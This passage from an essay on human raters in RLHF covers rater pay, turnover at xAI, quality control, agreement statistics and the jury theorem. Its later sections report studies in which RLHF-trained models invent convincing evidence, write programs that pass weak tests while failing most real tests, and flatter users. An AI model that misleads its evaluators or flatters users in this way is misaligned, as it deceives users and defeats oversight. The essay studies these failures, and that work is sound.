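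High pay doesn't necessarily make raters more independent. An attorney who loses a project paying $400 an hour for ten hours a week loses $4,000 a week, which is a strong reason not to annoy a reviewer. Economists have long argued that paying people more than they could earn elsewhere makes them work harder because they have more to lose. The same reasoning suggests they will be more reluctant to dissent. A practicing attorney who does this work on the side is in a much better position to disagree than one who has just lost a job, and Bianet reports that the specialist workforce includes both. It also reports that their work is precarious despite rates of $150 an hour or more. Katya's project ended days after she joined, which shows how little warning they may get.

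### What leaves with the workers

Hourly pay matters less if the job doesn't last long enough for a rater to learn it. In the American survey, the median respondent had been with their current employer for a year, and only 21 percent had stayed more than three years. So about half hadn't been there long enough to compare this year's model with last year's from their own work there.

The best-documented case of turnover is at xAI, which hires many of its tutors directly instead of relying mainly on vendors. Around September 5, 2025, the managers of the team that trains Grok began to disappear from the company's Slack. Briefly's *Leadership changes hit the xAI team training Grok*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting, says at least nine senior people appeared to have left a team that had about a dozen managers. The company then gave tutors less than 24 hours to finish tests that would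 decide their future roles. Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month* reports that two tutors stayed up all night to finish them. On September 12, the day the tests were due, xAI laid off at least 500 people. Membership of its internal Slack fell from more than 1,500 to about 1,000.

Three days later, the team's new head, Diego Pasini, told the remaining tutors that they could "breathe a sigh of relief" because the layoffs were over, and promised a 10 percent raise. A few hours later, xAI dismissed more than a hundred others.

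In an email to staff, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, the company described the cuts as a "strategic pivot" from generalists to specialists. Pasini said the team would grow to ten times its size, and new job advertisements offered $45 to $100 an hour, up from $35 to $65. Specialists may well judge answers about tax or medicine better than the people they replaced.

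The new plan didn't bring much stability, though. According to *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (Bhowmik, 2026), xAI laid off more workers in March 2026, and its head of medical, legal and scientific training left in April. Its head of finance training also left. In June the company paused hiring specialists, reportedly because its human resources staff couldn't keep up with the applicants, though sources didn't expect the pause to be permanent. A few days later it replaced Pasini with an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink division, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). The team then included "hundreds of experts", while ten times the roughly 900 people who remained in September 2025 would have been 9,000.

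Experienced tutors know things that newcomers can't easily find out. Suppose an earlier version of a model attached financial warnings to everything, so the company told tutors to mark down responses that included them. Tutors who remembered this would know that the rule was meant to stop needless warnings, and would probably make an exception for a user who is about to give away all their savings. New tutors would know only the rule, and they couldn't recognize an old fault that had returned after being fixed.

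Managers know even more of this history because they often settle the hard cases, and xAI lost most of its managers within days. Shortly after the first layoffs, it also closed many of its public Slack channels. If those channels held past discussions of hard cases, the remaining tutors may have lost the written record too.

Some of this knowledge can be kept after people leave. Engineers can save old prompts and run them on each new model, which catches returning faults more reliably than anyone's memory. Good guidelines give the reason for each rule. Newcomers may also notice problems that long-serving tutors have stopped seeing. An undated xAI job description for an *Onboarding & Training Specialist*, on Duke Capital Partners' job board, includes speeding up tutors' "ramp-up" and tracking their early progress, so xAI evidently knows that new tutors need help.

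None of these accounts of xAI includes a measurement of how the turnover affected the quality of the tutors' ratings. The company could have measured this fairly cheaply by having departing and new tutors rate the same few hundred replies, then asking specialists to examine the cases where the two groups differed. Losing a third of a team in one evening probably does some damage, but the published facts don't show whether Grok's ratings got noticeably worse.

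### Workers who let AI do the work

Workers who are short of time or interest can have an AI model do the task. In 2023, when chatbots were new, Veselovsky and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize a text and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of them used a language model. Summarizing was unusually easy to hand to a model, so even then the figure didn't apply to data work as a whole.

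Some contractors still use AI to do their work. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects in September 2026, and two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another contractor showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of the contractor's work. This contractor said they had "needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work or sense of contributing to society, which suggests a lack of purpose as much as a lack of time. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

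Other contractors check for work done with AI. They can't use AI detectors, which their instructions call unreliable, so they look for repeated words, AI-like punctuation such as too many dashes, and work finished suspiciously fast. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one sign, and they must not tell suspected contractors which signs they noticed, because that would make AI use easier to hide. When reviewers are unsure, they post examples in Slack and ask whether the text is AI-generated. One contractor said the answer is usually yes.

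That answer is only the opinion of other reviewers. If they wrongly accuse someone who likes using dashes, they may never find out, because the accused isn't told what the evidence was and can't easily rebut it. Speed is also an ambiguous clue, because many vendors reward it. Most of the other clues depend on written text, so when a rater only chooses between two replies, a reviewer has little to go on except how long the choice took.

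GlobalLogic told raters working on Google's models to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, instead of spending an hour on their own research, according to Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. A rater who checks Gemini's answer by asking Gemini may only confirm its mistake, leaving the developer with a record in which a person appears to have verified the answer.

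Developers sometimes have AI models do the rating, which can be sensible. They then know which ratings came from a model and can test how well that model rates. When workers secretly use AI, the developer lacks this information, and the human judgment it paid for may be missing from the tasks where it mattered most.

### Sabotage, haste and errors that don't cancel

The contractor who told Cox they sometimes chose the worst answers did so to sabotage the training. They had felt guilty about the work at first.

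The idealized formula for RLHF supports the contractor's doubt that this made much difference, at least when only a few alienated workers act alone and a clear majority of honest raters agree. Suppose 60 percent of honest raters choose the plain letter to the brother. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the finished model writes that letter 98.3 percent of the time. If a tenth of the workforce starts choosing at random, the plain letter's share of the ratings falls to 59 percent, and the model still writes it 97.4 percent of the time. If that tenth instead picks the opposite of what it prefers, the share falls to 58 percent, and the model writes the letter 96.2 percent of the time.

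Haste can do much more damage, because it may push many people in the same direction. Suppose 55 percent of raters with enough time would prefer the letter with the warning. By the same formula, the model includes the warning in 88 percent of its letters. If a fifth of the raters are then put on a tight timer and always pick the plain letter because it is shorter and has no claims to check, the warning's share of the ratings drops to 44 percent. The model then includes the warning in only 8 percent of its letters, even though no rater meant any harm and most of those with enough time still preferred it.

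In the example, hurried raters all prefer the shorter reply, but real ones might instead favor whichever reply looks more thorough. The people who liked impressive vocabulary in Juzek and Ward's experiment may have done this. Either way, a large workforce corrects for carelessness only to the extent that its members are careless in different ways, which seems unlikely when thousands of raters have the same timer and the same pay rule.

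Raters' emotional state could cause similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or distressing material gradually changes which replies raters prefer. They write the chance that a rater in state s prefers reply A as

P(A preferred to B, in state s) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

This is the standard formula, except that each reply's score now depends on the rater's state. The state is a kind of hidden context, and the reward model learns from the average across raters' states. If calm raters choose reply A 60 percent of the time, strained raters choose it 45 percent of the time, and each group provides half of the ratings, the average is 52.5 percent. At β = 0.1, the finished model would produce A about 73 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent if all the raters were calm.

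Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain could affect ratings in two ways. Workers might carry it over from labeling violent or abusive material to an ordinary comparison task at the same vendor, or the comparisons themselves might contain distressing conversations. They suspect that strained raters may reward replies that offer immediate, intense emotional validation, which could teach a chatbot to comfort people the way those raters wanted to be comforted.

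This idea is still only a hypothesis, and the paper presents it as one. It lists five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but doesn't claim that the effect exists in any particular model. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and there is much less about workers who compare replies. Outsiders would struggle to test the idea because the datasets they can get usually don't record a rater's workload, breaks or earlier tasks. Vendors that time every task could test part of it, for instance by checking whether the same raters' preferences drift over a long shift.

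### Would more money or more time help?

Paying raters more may not improve their ratings. In a 2009 experiment, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts varied what they paid Mechanical Turk workers for sorting images and solving word puzzles. Workers who earned more per task did more tasks but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so they apparently felt no better paid than the others did. The method of payment did affect quality, since workers who were paid only after completing a quota did better work, for less money, than workers paid for each item.

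This result supports the view that how workers are paid matters more than the amount. Raising a Telus worker's rate from $14 to $20 would make life easier, but the worker would still be unpaid for every minute beyond the estimate. Paying for the time a task actually takes would remove that penalty. It would also give workers who would rather do nothing less reason to hurry, which is presumably why vendors use timers. A vendor can deal with this by checking the work of people who are consistently slow, instead of refusing to pay for the extra minutes on every task.

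However, the 2009 experiment used images and word puzzles, which have right answers, and its workers had chosen small tasks for small sums. We can't infer from it how a lawyer would use an extra half hour, or whether financially secure people are more willing to contradict a reviewer. For factual replies, a developer could test the effect of extra time by randomly giving raters five, fifteen or thirty minutes at the same hourly wage and comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

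The letters to the brother have no answer key, so the developer would have to measure whether raters change their minds when given more time. It could let raters choose after five minutes, pay them to spend another fifteen on the same pair, and then ask again. If almost nobody switched, the short time limit would be doing little harm to such judgments. If many switched, mostly in one direction, the developer would know that its model was learning people's first reactions, and roughly how those differ from what the same people think after some reflection.

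## What does quality control check?

A company can't judge a rater by how well the finished model behaves. Training mixes annotations from many people and AI models, so nobody can trace a good or bad answer back to one rater, as Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. Vendors and researchers therefore have to check raters directly, mostly by comparing a rater's answers with somebody else's.

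### From the entry test to the removal of outliers

Before starting real work, a new rater reads the guidelines, studies worked examples and takes a test on them. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) presents a benchmark for chatbot advice that loses sight of the user's goal. Under its manual for raters, annotation that departs from the guidelines "will not be accepted". The researchers gave two lay raters scoring instructions, worked examples and a comprehension check based on this manual, then had them score 191 responses. The two raters' scores closely matched each other's and the researchers' own. This shows that people can learn to apply the rubric as its designers do, but not that the designers are right about what good advice is.

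Once the rater starts work, the vendor mixes in golden questions, whose answers it already knows. It also gives some tasks to a second rater and compares the results. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reposts a Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, the vendor whose raters assess Google's Gemini. One of them said that when two raters' scores differed, they had to hold a "consensus meeting". In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". This is one worker's account, and discussion can also improve accuracy if one rater has missed something. Either way, the vendor ends up with two matching ratings and may have no record that the raters disagreed.

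Next, reviewers check a sample of the ratings, and sometimes other reviewers check their work. They look for signs of AI use and correct ratings that seem wrong, but how often they make corrections depends partly on how much work it takes. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) had people check labels they believed an AI had produced. Participants corrected fewer labels when they had to supply the right value as well as mark the error. A reviewer's approval may therefore mean only that the rating didn't seem bad enough to fix.

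Finally, engineers can calculate how often each rater matches the others and drop the people with the lowest scores, along with everything they rated.

### How much golden questions can reveal

Suppose a vendor hides ten golden questions in a rater's work and requires a perfect score. A careful rater who errs 10 percent of the time passes with probability 0.9^10, or 0.35. A careless one who errs 30 percent of the time passes with probability 0.7^10, or 0.03. This test stops nearly all the careless raters, but it also fails about two-thirds of the careful ones. The vendor can lower the pass mark or ask more questions:

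| Pass mark | Rater who errs 10% of the time | Rater who errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 35% pass | 3% pass |
| 9 of 10 | 74% | 15% |
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 38% |
| 80 of 100 | 99.9% | 2% |

A test with a hundred questions distinguishes the two raters very well, but the vendor must pay for a hundred answers it already had. The table also assumes that each rater's error rate is fixed. Liu and colleagues consider what happens when raters adjust their effort to the test.

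They use a standard economic model in which a principal (here the company) hires an agent (the rater) whose effort it can't observe. The company first offers a contract, with base pay and a bonus for passing a test of n golden questions. The rater then chooses how hard to work, weighing the chance of the bonus against the effort. The company anticipates this choice when it sets the pay and the pass mark.

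Suppose the pass mark is 80 percent. A rater who gets 90 percent of answers right almost always passes a test of 100 golden questions, so there is little reason to be that careful. At 85 percent accuracy, the rater would still pass about 93 percent of the time. If the company uses 1,000 golden questions to measure accuracy more precisely, the rater can drop to 82 percent and still pass about 95 percent of the time. A more precise test lets raters work closer to the pass mark, where the result remains uncertain.

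Liu and colleagues prove that with a strategic rater, this uncertainty shrinks slowly as the company adds questions. If the contract is to produce the effort the company wants, the variance of the pass-or-fail result falls at a rate of order 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions, and no contract can guarantee a better rate. Going from 100 to 1,000 questions therefore reduces the variance by a factor of about four. If effort were instead fixed at some distance above the pass mark, the variance would shrink exponentially, so if the first 100 questions reduced it to a tenth, 1,000 would reduce it to one ten-billionth. The remaining uncertainty costs the company money, because careful raters sometimes lose the bonus through bad luck, and people who dislike risk want extra pay to accept that.

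Real raters probably can't aim so precisely, because many don't know exactly what standard they have to meet. Keeping the pass mark secret makes it harder for raters to do the bare minimum, but it also leaves honest raters unsure whether their work will pass.

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for good golden questions from their theory. The answer should be nearly certain, because otherwise a "wrong" answer may come from a thoughtful rater with a different opinion. The question should also look like an ordinary task, so that raters can't save their effort for the test questions. To find such questions, Liu and colleagues run a reward model over many pairs of replies and keep the pairs where it predicts with the most confidence which reply people would prefer. They suggest that experts check the selection.

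In one experiment, 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for research participants, each did nine tasks, choosing the safer of two replies each time. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base pay. The golden questions looked like all the others for 45 people, while for the other 45 the same two questions included an instruction saying which reply to select.

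| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven tasks, if both golden questions were right | If at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary task | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Raters who passed the disguised questions scored 11 percentage points higher on the other tasks than those who failed, compared with a gap of 7 points for the obvious questions. This fits the theory, but the experiment was small. Each person did only seven tasks, so 11 points is less than one task per person, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. People who failed a disguised question still got about four-fifths of the other tasks right, so a vendor that dismissed them all would lose many decent raters.

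The other seven tasks also had fairly clear answers, because Liu and colleagues selected pairs where a reward model agreed confidently with earlier human choices. The experiment therefore measured how often people gave the answer most others would give. That is a good sign of attention, but it doesn't show how someone judges the two letters to the brother. If raters split 60–40 on those letters, the pair fails the first criterion, and a sensible vendor would never use it as a golden question. So golden questions can't check judgment on the contested questions of value where oversight matters most.

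One version of the theory assumes that a rater either pays attention and answers as the general population would, or picks at random. The test would therefore count a careful rater's unusual opinions as a lack of effort. Using a reward model to choose the questions adds another risk. If the model has confidently learned something false from earlier raters, such as that any mention of sustainability makes a reply worse, its golden questions will penalize raters who know better, unless the experts notice the error.

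### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

When a vendor has no answer key, it can measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often workers give the same answer to the same task. The raw percentage can be misleading. Suppose two raters each judge whether 100 replies are safe. Both call 82 of them safe and 2 unsafe. They disagree about the other 16, with each rater calling eight of them unsafe. They agree 84 percent of the time, but of the 18 replies that at least one rater called unsafe, they agree on only 2.

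But each rater called 90 replies safe and 10 unsafe. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have said "safe" for 81 percent of the replies (0.9 × 0.9) and "unsafe" for 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). They would have agreed 82 percent of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If both raters had instead agreed that 42 replies were safe and 42 unsafe, with the same 16 disagreements, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.68. If chance agreement was also about half among OpenAI's screened labelers in 2022, their 72.6 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

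The low kappa in the example reflects a real problem. When one rater calls a reply unsafe, the other agrees only two times in ten. A third rater who clicked "safe" every time would agree with each of them on 90 replies, more than they agree on with each other. This rater's kappa would be 0, which is correct but not far below the 0.11 of two people who may both have worked carefully.

A vendor could raise kappa to 1 by discarding the 16 contested replies and keeping the other 84. But those 16 are among the only 18 replies that anyone had called unsafe. If some of them really were dangerous, discarding them would make the data much worse for training a safe model, despite the higher kappa.

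Researchers do discard contested items. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots apply a user's remembered preferences only when appropriate, includes only cases on which all three annotators agreed. It excludes, for example, cases where some annotators found a distinctive format easier to read and others found it inappropriate in formal writing. This makes sense because a test needs an answer key, but it means a chatbot can do very well without facing any case on which reasonable people differ.

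### Why raters disagree

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists three broad explanations for disagreement among annotators: problems with the design or quality of the work, ambiguous text, and differences in perspective. Developers should rewrite unclear guidelines and stop using careless annotators, but when careful annotators disagree because their values differ, there is no error to fix.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why raters disagree in two public datasets of preference comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They used the individual ratings, whereas earlier releases had included only combined ones. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large differences more heavily, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Raters had conflicting preferences on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

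The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the causes. More than 75 percent of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a vague request. For example, when asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one chatbot wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Some raters wanted the detail and others didn't. Errors in the replies played a part in 14 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. These percentages are rough, because Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the texts and their kappa when classifying them was just under 0.6. Still, carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement.

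*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested whether it matters how the task is framed. Thirty-three graduate students judged 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. They rated each reply separately from 1 to 5. At another time, they saw the same replies in pairs, chose the better one or neither, and said how much better it was. Two students judged each pair in both formats. The instructions were deliberately general so that the students could decide for themselves what "quality" meant.

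Overall agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for separate ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But the students disagreed about different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two students' scores were at least three points apart. About 10 percent of the items were ambiguous when the students rated replies separately and 13 percent when they compared them, but the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. When small language models did the labeling, they disagreed about another set of items. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are "universally ambiguous" and that disagreement depends largely on the format and on who does the rating.

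The students also disagreed with themselves. The preference implied by a student's separate ratings matched the same student's direct choice only 60 percent of the time, counting "neither" as a third option. Two different students using the same format matched 54 to 59 percent of the time, so changing the format altered the answers about as much as changing the person. Some of the mismatch between formats may be ordinary inconsistency, since each student used each format only once and might have changed some answers even in the same format. With only two students per item, chance also has a large effect on which items look ambiguous.

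This makes it risky to discard ambiguous items. When Dsouza and Kovatchev did so, kappa rose to about 0.7 in both formats, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. But a different format would have led them to discard mostly different items, so a high kappa after filtering doesn't show that the filter removed the truly difficult cases.

Other details of the task can affect the answers. Beck found that people labeled tweets differently depending on whether two questions appeared on one screen or two, and became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they worked through the task.

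Instructions can also lead workers to agree, sometimes in ways that nobody intended. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 language benchmarks whose questions were written by crowdworkers who had first read a few examples. On average, about 73 percent of the examples in the instructions shared a simple word pattern, which then appeared in about 61 percent of the workers' questions. For one benchmark about the duration of events, every example contained "how long", and so did nearly 88 percent of the workers' questions, though they could have used "the duration" or "how much time". When the researchers left out the examples for two benchmarks, the patterns became much less common.

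The pattern also affected the models, which partly learned the habits of whoever wrote the instructions. Smaller models trained only on questions with the pattern scored about a quarter lower on questions without it, and larger models scored about 8 percent lower.

Those workers wrote questions, and raters who choose between replies may copy examples less than they did. But if the preferred reply in every worked example in a company's guidelines includes a financial warning, raters may start to favor warnings in general, even if no rule requires it. Having a second rater score the same replies won't expose the problem, because that rater has read the same examples. Raters would agree more often, and one who ignored the pattern would look unreliable.

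### Who gets removed

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when researchers drop raters because of their answers. The test required data with many raters per item and a record of which raters were spammers, meaning people who click through without doing the work. Only two of the 22 datasets considered qualified. In one, 123 people had judged the same 350 items for harmful language, and earlier checks had identified 19 of them (15 percent) as spammers. The other was an opinion survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of whom (19 percent) were spammers.

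Fleisig and colleagues applied three common filters, one of which scored raters by their average agreement (kappa) with the others. The filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 percent of raters. When they removed more than about 5 percent, they moved the average answer away from that of the genuine raters. In the survey data, no filter classified people more accurately than treating everyone as genuine. A filter can beat that baseline only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers, so at least half of the people removed at every setting were genuine.

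The filters failed because they assume that spammers answer at random. Most real spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with the majority more often than a thoughtful rater with a minority opinion, so the filters are more likely to drop the thoughtful rater.

Two datasets can't establish how often this happens at commercial vendors, which can also look at timing and golden questions. But those vendors can lose dissenters too. Suppose a rater works under the 97 percent rule that a GlobalLogic worker described, and departs from the reference answer only on the one reply in 20 that has a fault the guidelines overlook. That rater scores 95 percent and fails, while a colleague who noticed nothing scores 100. Under such a rule, raters who report overlooked problems can pass only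 if those problems are rare.

Many workers will adapt before this happens. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes workers, particularly in the Global South, who set aside their own views and guess "what the requester wants" because they fear they won't get paid. Its claim that high agreement scores require researchers to eliminate dissenting annotators or labels is too strong. The two lay raters for *When Empathy Misses the Goal* had kappas of about 0.8 to 0.9 with each other after studying a clear rubric, though even that kind of agreement depends on the rater accepting the rubric.

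The right answer can also change when the rules do. Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic rater, told the Guardian that Gemini was forbidden to say racial slurs at all until February 2025, when it was allowed to repeat a slur if the user had used it first. Google says its policy on hate speech hasn't changed, though in December 2024 it added an exception for cases where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. If Sawyer is right, a rater who kept marking down every repeated slur would have become inaccurate when the rule changed. Updated golden questions would show that the rater hadn't followed the new rule, but they couldn't show whether the rule was a mistake.

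Quality control can show that raters read the replies and applied the guidelines, but not that the guidelines are right. Unless someone examines the ratings from raters who fail the checks, quality control may remove the best evidence that something is wrong.

### Would ratings be noise without these checks?

A vendor could reply that without quality control, the answers wouldn't be worth examining. If 15 to 19 percent of raters are spammers, as in the two datasets that Fleisig and colleagues used, a developer can't treat every unusual answer as an insight. Even a rater who is trying to answer well has usually made a mistake if they give a different drug dose from their colleagues.

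Careless answers also make minority views harder to recover. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method that tries to separate consistent disagreement between groups from spam. In its simulations, when the share of spam rose from zero to 25 percent, the method became about 4 percent less accurate at recovering the minority's answers. A minority has fewer people, so it provides fewer good answers to outweigh the bad ones. A dissenter is also more credible if the developer can see that they do careful work.

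This is a convincing argument for checking effort, but a weaker one for removing people because they disagree. A vendor can use golden questions with clear answers and records of how long people take to find out who is paying attention. It can then keep all the ratings from those who pass, including the unusual ones. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using such signals in addition to the pattern of answers. A rater who passes 95 of 100 clear questions and still objects to a whole class of replies is probably not clicking at random, so someone should find out what the objection is.

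Some researchers now keep disagreement as data. Zhang and colleagues released the individual ratings behind their two datasets, including the high-disagreement pairs that the original release of HelpSteer2 had left out. They found that standard reward models favor one reply about as strongly when raters are divided as when they agree. They then trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number, and these better identified the pairs people disagree about. Munir and colleagues describe another method, "jury learning", in which a developer chooses the makeup of a simulated jury. Changing the jury altered 14 percent of decisions about whether a comment was toxic.

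Keeping disagreement is expensive because a developer has to pay several people to judge the same thing. A Google study, reported by The Decoder, simulated thousands of combinations of budgets and numbers of raters, using five real datasets about toxic language, chatbot safety and offensiveness. It found that fewer than ten raters per example wasn't enough. For InstructGPT, OpenAI mostly used one rater per comparison. With ten, the same budget would pay for a tenth as many comparisons.

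Even a developer that pays for this must decide what to do with the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues suggest using their method to remove contested examples from tests in which one chatbot judges another. This is reasonable because such tests can unfairly penalize a model for asking a user to clarify a vague request. But a developer could use the same method on its training data, either to learn why careful raters object to certain replies or just to delete those replies.

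## Can careful raters catch a capable model's faults?

Raters could approve a reply that contains an invented statistic even if their vendor pays for all the time a task takes, keeps every attentive rater and records their disagreements. Spotting an invented statistic takes knowledge or research as well as care. The best argument that individual raters' mistakes needn't matter is that a large group can be right far more often than any of its members.

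### The jury theorem and its limits

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a jury reaches the right verdict by majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each of n raters picks the right one with probability p. If n is odd and the raters' errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

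If each rater is independently right 60 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time. So a developer could get almost perfect judgments from many mediocre raters, none of whom would need to be an expert or know what the others thought.

By the same theorem, if each rater is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 101 raters is right about 2 percent of the time. The theorem also assumes that raters make errors independently, which they don't when the same thing misleads everyone. Suppose a fifth of the replies contain a fault that most people overlook, and each rater is right 20 percent of the time on those replies and 70 percent of the time on the others. Raters are still right 60 percent of the time on average.

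| Number of raters | Majority right, errors independent | Majority right, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 68% |
| 25 | 85% | 79% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

When raters share a blind spot, the majority vote of a large panel gets nearly all of the ordinary replies right and nearly all of the deceptive ones wrong, so hiring more raters can't raise its accuracy above 80 percent. If all the raters always made the same mistakes, the majority would be no better than one rater. With only five raters, the two columns are practically the same, so a company that uses small panels could have a serious blind spot without it showing in the panels' overall accuracy.

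Real raters seem to share many of their errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, 475 people recruited through Prolific used online research to check whether sentences from Gemini's replies were accurate. Individual ratings matched the reference labels 75.1 percent of the time. If five raters with that accuracy made errors independently, their majority vote would match about 90 percent of the time. The actual majorities, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, matched 80.6 percent of the time. The researchers counted tied votes as "inaccurate", which may explain some of the shortfall, but a shortfall would also occur if some sentences fool most of the people who check them.

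### Wrong answers that became more convincing

RLHF can make this problem worse because it rewards whatever raters approve of, including answers they approve by mistake. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at its task or just better at persuading people that it is right.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem. They compared each model before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.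 Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version they were judging.

For the passages, the researchers trained one reward model on judgments by people who had evaluated similar arguments without a time limit, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, the public site also known as LMArena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate how the students checked programs.

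After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the models were barely more often correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose sharply:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments made without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
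| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first two rows, the share of evaluators fooled rises from less than half to more than half, which is especially harmful to a majority vote. Suppose every wrong answer had the same chance of fooling each evaluator, independently. Before training, a majority vote of 101 evaluators would have approved about 3 percent of the wrong answers in the first row and about 25 percent in the second. After training, it would have approved more than 99 percent in both. Real answers vary in how convincing they are, so the actual change would be smaller, but a bigger panel would probably still have made the results worse.

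The evaluators kept trying after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes for passages from both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote a few more tests for them. Between 71 and 90 percent of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model's training, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

RLHF had changed the answers themselves. Before it, a model arguing for a wrong answer might start by defending one choice and end by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. One model made up quotations with economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, and the programs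 often passed all three to five tests that a student wrote. One such program passed only 27 percent of the full set of tests for its problem, while the version from before RLHF had passed 58 percent but failed the student's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward. Those models did get better at the tasks and misled people much less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. The researchers hadn't asked for deception, and the result can be explained without assuming that the model intended it.

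Both models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and evaluators with an hour per answer would surely have caught more errors. But removing the time limit only for the people whose judgments train the reward model wouldn't have solved the problem, because the first reward model was already trained on judgments made without a time limit. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check the results are also human and could be fooled in the same way.

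### Flattery

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users too much. Flattery is harder to define as a fault than a wrong answer, because a model should often agree with the user. For example, if a user has already decided to invest in a brother's restaurant and can afford it, a warm letter supporting the decision may be just what they need.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers had made for the 2022 study. They had GPT-4 describe how the two replies differed on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choice. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply they chose. The effect was modest, since no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than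 about six percentage points. Crowdworkers also favored truthful replies.

In another experiment, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one of them. For each, five crowdworkers chose, without looking anything up, between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed persuasively. They usually preferred the correction, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The test was tough because the researchers had used a model of human preferences to pick each agreeable reply from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeable replies weren't flattering them. When they chose those replies, it was because they couldn't tell that they were false, the same weakness that Wen and colleagues found.

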